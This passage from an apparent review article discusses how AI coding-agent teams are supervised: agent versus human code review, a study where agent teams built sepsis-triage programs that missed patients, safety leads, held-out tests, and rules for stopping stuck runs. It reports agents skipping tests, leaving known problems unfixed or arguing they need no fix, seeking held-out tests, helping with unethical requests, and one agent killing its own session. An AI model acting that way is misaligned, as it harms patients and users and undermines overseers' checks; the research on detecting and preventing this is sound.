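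In his view, agents' work can be easier to audit than people's. A review agent can check every change at any hour, run the tests itself and produce a structured report that other programs can search. Anyone can rerun the check later. A human reviewer usually leaves a few informal comments, and nobody can replay what the reviewer looked at. Cursor's logs partly support this, because few companies could reconstruct a human team's work command by command.

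Work that can be audited may still go unchecked, though. Monperrus calls agent reviews deterministic, but a language model can give different answers about the same change, so only the tests are strictly repeatable. He ran no experiments, and the results from *CR-Bench-v2*, published five months later, are well short of what his proposal needs. He also concedes that a model may overlook the same vulnerabilities in review that it tends to introduce when writing code, and suggests having several different agents agree before a merge.

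Carlini and Monperrus disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Carlini worries about software that nobody has personally verified, and Monperrus would still have a person approve high-risk changes, new designs and code for which someone is legally accountable. They disagree mainly over routine changes. A tired reviewer who glances at such a change for a minute probably adds little, but the evidence that an agent can take over the whole job of review is weak.

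### When no agent checks the whole program

Reviewing changes one at a time can miss problems that appear only when the parts run together. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied who notices such problems. The researchers gave the same tasks to single agents and to teams of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight programmers who couldn't message one another. They used five Claude models and ran most combinations about 30 times.

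In one task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000. It could not do both, because the budget covered treatment for at most 14 of the 100 test patients and 28 had sepsis. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases the program caught, so it mainly showed which goal the agents had favoured.

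Teams of agents built programs that caught fewer cases than a single agent's did. Teams scored 59 percentage points lower with Mythos Preview, the most capable model, and about 35 points lower with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. With the other two models, the gap was 5 points or less. In a second task, agents built a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's behaviour alone, or in a team on one task, therefore did not reliably predict how a team would behave on another task.

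Srinivasan and colleagues then had a model read the transcripts of every run. On the sepsis task, teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, so they were less likely to see that it was missing patients. With Mythos Preview, teams that did see the problem were also less likely to attempt a repair, a pattern social psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Some agents said another agent should fix the problem, some argued that it didn't need fixing, and others said nothing.

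Differences in testing, noticing and repairing statistically accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task and 16% in the recommender task, though the 16% could have been chance. The experimenters didn't control these behaviours, so the 84% isn't proof that the behaviours caused the sepsis gap.

The table shows how much different changes raised the safety score above the ordinary team's, after adjusting for the model.

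| Change | Sepsis, percentage points | Recommender, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 (could be chance) | 4.3 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 (could be chance) |
| Safety document and safety lead | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| A single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The safety lead was one of the programmers, who was responsible for the safety of the finished program and could edit any file. The safety document was a specification that the manager wrote before dividing the work. It seems to have helped by making agents' individual decisions more cautious, and it didn't make them test more. Only the combination of lead and document was reliable across both tasks, and even then Opus 4.6 was about 8 points short of a single agent on the recommender.

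Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably close the gap, whether the reviewers were the manager, other programmers or dedicated agents. Nor did it help to ask reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system, or to tell every programmer that they were personally responsible for that safety.

In a third set of tasks, teams wrote consulting proposals, some for unethical requests such as evading sanctions. Teams using Claude Opus 4.1 scored lower on ethics than a single agent. Adding an ethics lead with authority over the team brought the score above the single agent's, and a safety document raised it further. Most of the other models had smaller gaps to begin with.

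All of these results come from Claude models. The tasks also forced a choice between two goals, so a team that missed more sepsis patients came closer to its budget. If no agent had run the finished program, none of them knew what balance the team had chosen, which weakens the argument that the team just weighed the goals differently.

### What a safety lead has that a coordinator lacked

The result with the safety lead seems to conflict with the University College London experiments, where naming a coordinator made no reliable difference to coding success. But that coordinator had only a title, and the other agents didn't know about it. The safety lead had a specific job that no other agent had, and permission to change other agents' code. The two studies also measured different things. A team can pass a fixed set of tests with nobody in charge, but the sepsis task required somebody to notice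 a problem that no single programmer's assignment covered.

The choice of model probably doesn't explain the difference. Both studies used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and with that model the lead raised the sepsis score by about 16 points. But the same model gained nothing from a lead on the recommender, so giving an agent authority isn't enough by itself. A team working on a compiler might make one agent responsible for old features that new work keeps breaking, but nobody seems to have tested that.

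### Checks that don't require reading everything

Held-out tests are the least laborious way to check a fast-moving team's work, because a machine can run them on every version. Their results are trustworthy only if the agents can't access the tests, and agents do look for them.

Extra reviewers are a weaker safeguard if each one misses as much as the best agents in *CR-Bench-v2* did. Three reviewers that each found a third of the bugs would together miss about 30% of them, even if their mistakes were independent. Cursor hasn't published how many errors each of its varied reviewers catches.

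Written design decisions give a supervisor something short to read, and the safety document suggests that they can also change how agents behave. But the documents agents write may not match the code, as Anthropic warns about the C compiler's documentation, so a person or a test still has to compare the two.

Clean snapshots let people ignore the temporary errors between versions. A supervisor can test and read one repaired version a day instead of thousands of commits. But the finished code may still be too long to read. At 500 lines an hour, an assumed but reasonable pace, one person would need about 80 working weeks to read the browser's 1.6 million lines.

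Limits on what agents may do are useful because they don't depend on anyone's judgement during the run. Carlini let his agents run commands without asking permission, but he put each agent in its own container. One agent accidentally ran a command that killed every copy of the shell program in its container, including the one running the agent, which ended its session. On an ordinary computer, the same command could have interrupted other people's work.

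Human checkpoints work best if people save their time for the riskiest changes. Bhati proposes strict checks for changes to systems such as payments or login, and light checks for documentation. If 1% of Cursor's 1,000 commits an hour were risky enough to need a person, one reviewer could spend six minutes on each. But someone has to identify that 1% correctly, and the sepsis teams' failures came from parts that may each have looked harmless. At least one checkpoint should therefore examine how the whole finished program behaves.

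### Whether thrashing is a reason to stop

Some harnesses step in when an agent keeps repeating itself. The harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) sends a reminder after five identical tool calls in a row and ends the run after eight identical calls that all fail. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) uses fixed rules to detect repeated failures and tells the agent to try something else. A rule that detects only identical calls could miss an agent that makes a slightly different failed repair each time. *TokenEconomizer* (2026) therefore has a second model judge whether a flagged agent is stuck, with instructions to let the agent continue if there is any sign of progress.

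Failure is much harder to predict before an agent is obviously stuck. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 147,002 recorded attempts to fix software issues, using models to predict success from the first 20,000 tokens of each attempt. The models could distinguish easy issues from hard ones to some extent. But given one successful and one failed attempt at the same issue, they were no better than chance at telling which was which.

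Letting agents continue usually worked better than stopping attempts that looked unpromising and starting again. It solved more issues and used fewer tokens in 216 of 224 combinations of model, budget and stopping rule. In one of the four setups, with a limit of 75,000 tokens, agents solved 46.2% of issues when they continued and 41.5% when the harness restarted the half that looked least promising.

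*Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) is more optimistic about early warnings. It finds that agents that read the code before editing it succeed more often, and suggests flagging agents that start editing too soon. The two results may be compatible. Better agents may generally read first, even if reading first doesn't predict which of one agent's attempts will succeed.

A team on a long project can keep its code when it stops, so stopping loses less work. *Continue or Restart?* describes an earlier system that kept a failed attempt's edits for the next agent. This raised its success rate from 66.6% to 71.8%, while starting from nothing raised it only to 66.8%. Pausing a team to change its plan or rules could therefore be worthwhile even if starting over isn't.

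Rising merge conflicts are a better sign of waste than of eventual failure. Lin paused one SQLite run after more than 70,000 conflicts, but the same harness with a stronger planner eventually passed the whole test suite. Ogenrwot and Businge found that conflict rates differ significantly between coding agents, so a supervisor should compare a team's rate with its own earlier record rather than with a general norm.

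A sensible warning would require both a rise in conflicts and a lack of progress on the tests, because either can be harmless by itself, as Cursor's SQLite runs showed. Over a two-week run, a rule that is checked once an hour and is wrong 1% of the time will raise about three false alarms. That is acceptable if an alarm makes a person look at the project, but not if it ends the run. A stop can also be limited to part of the project, like the block that Cursor puts on overgrown files.

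Nobody seems to have published a test of such a rule on a large team, and Bhati lists how best to decide when to stop a long run as an open research question. Counting conflicts would also not reveal the failure in the sepsis experiment. Each programmer there wrote a separate part, so the team could have had no conflicts and still produced a program that missed most of the patients.
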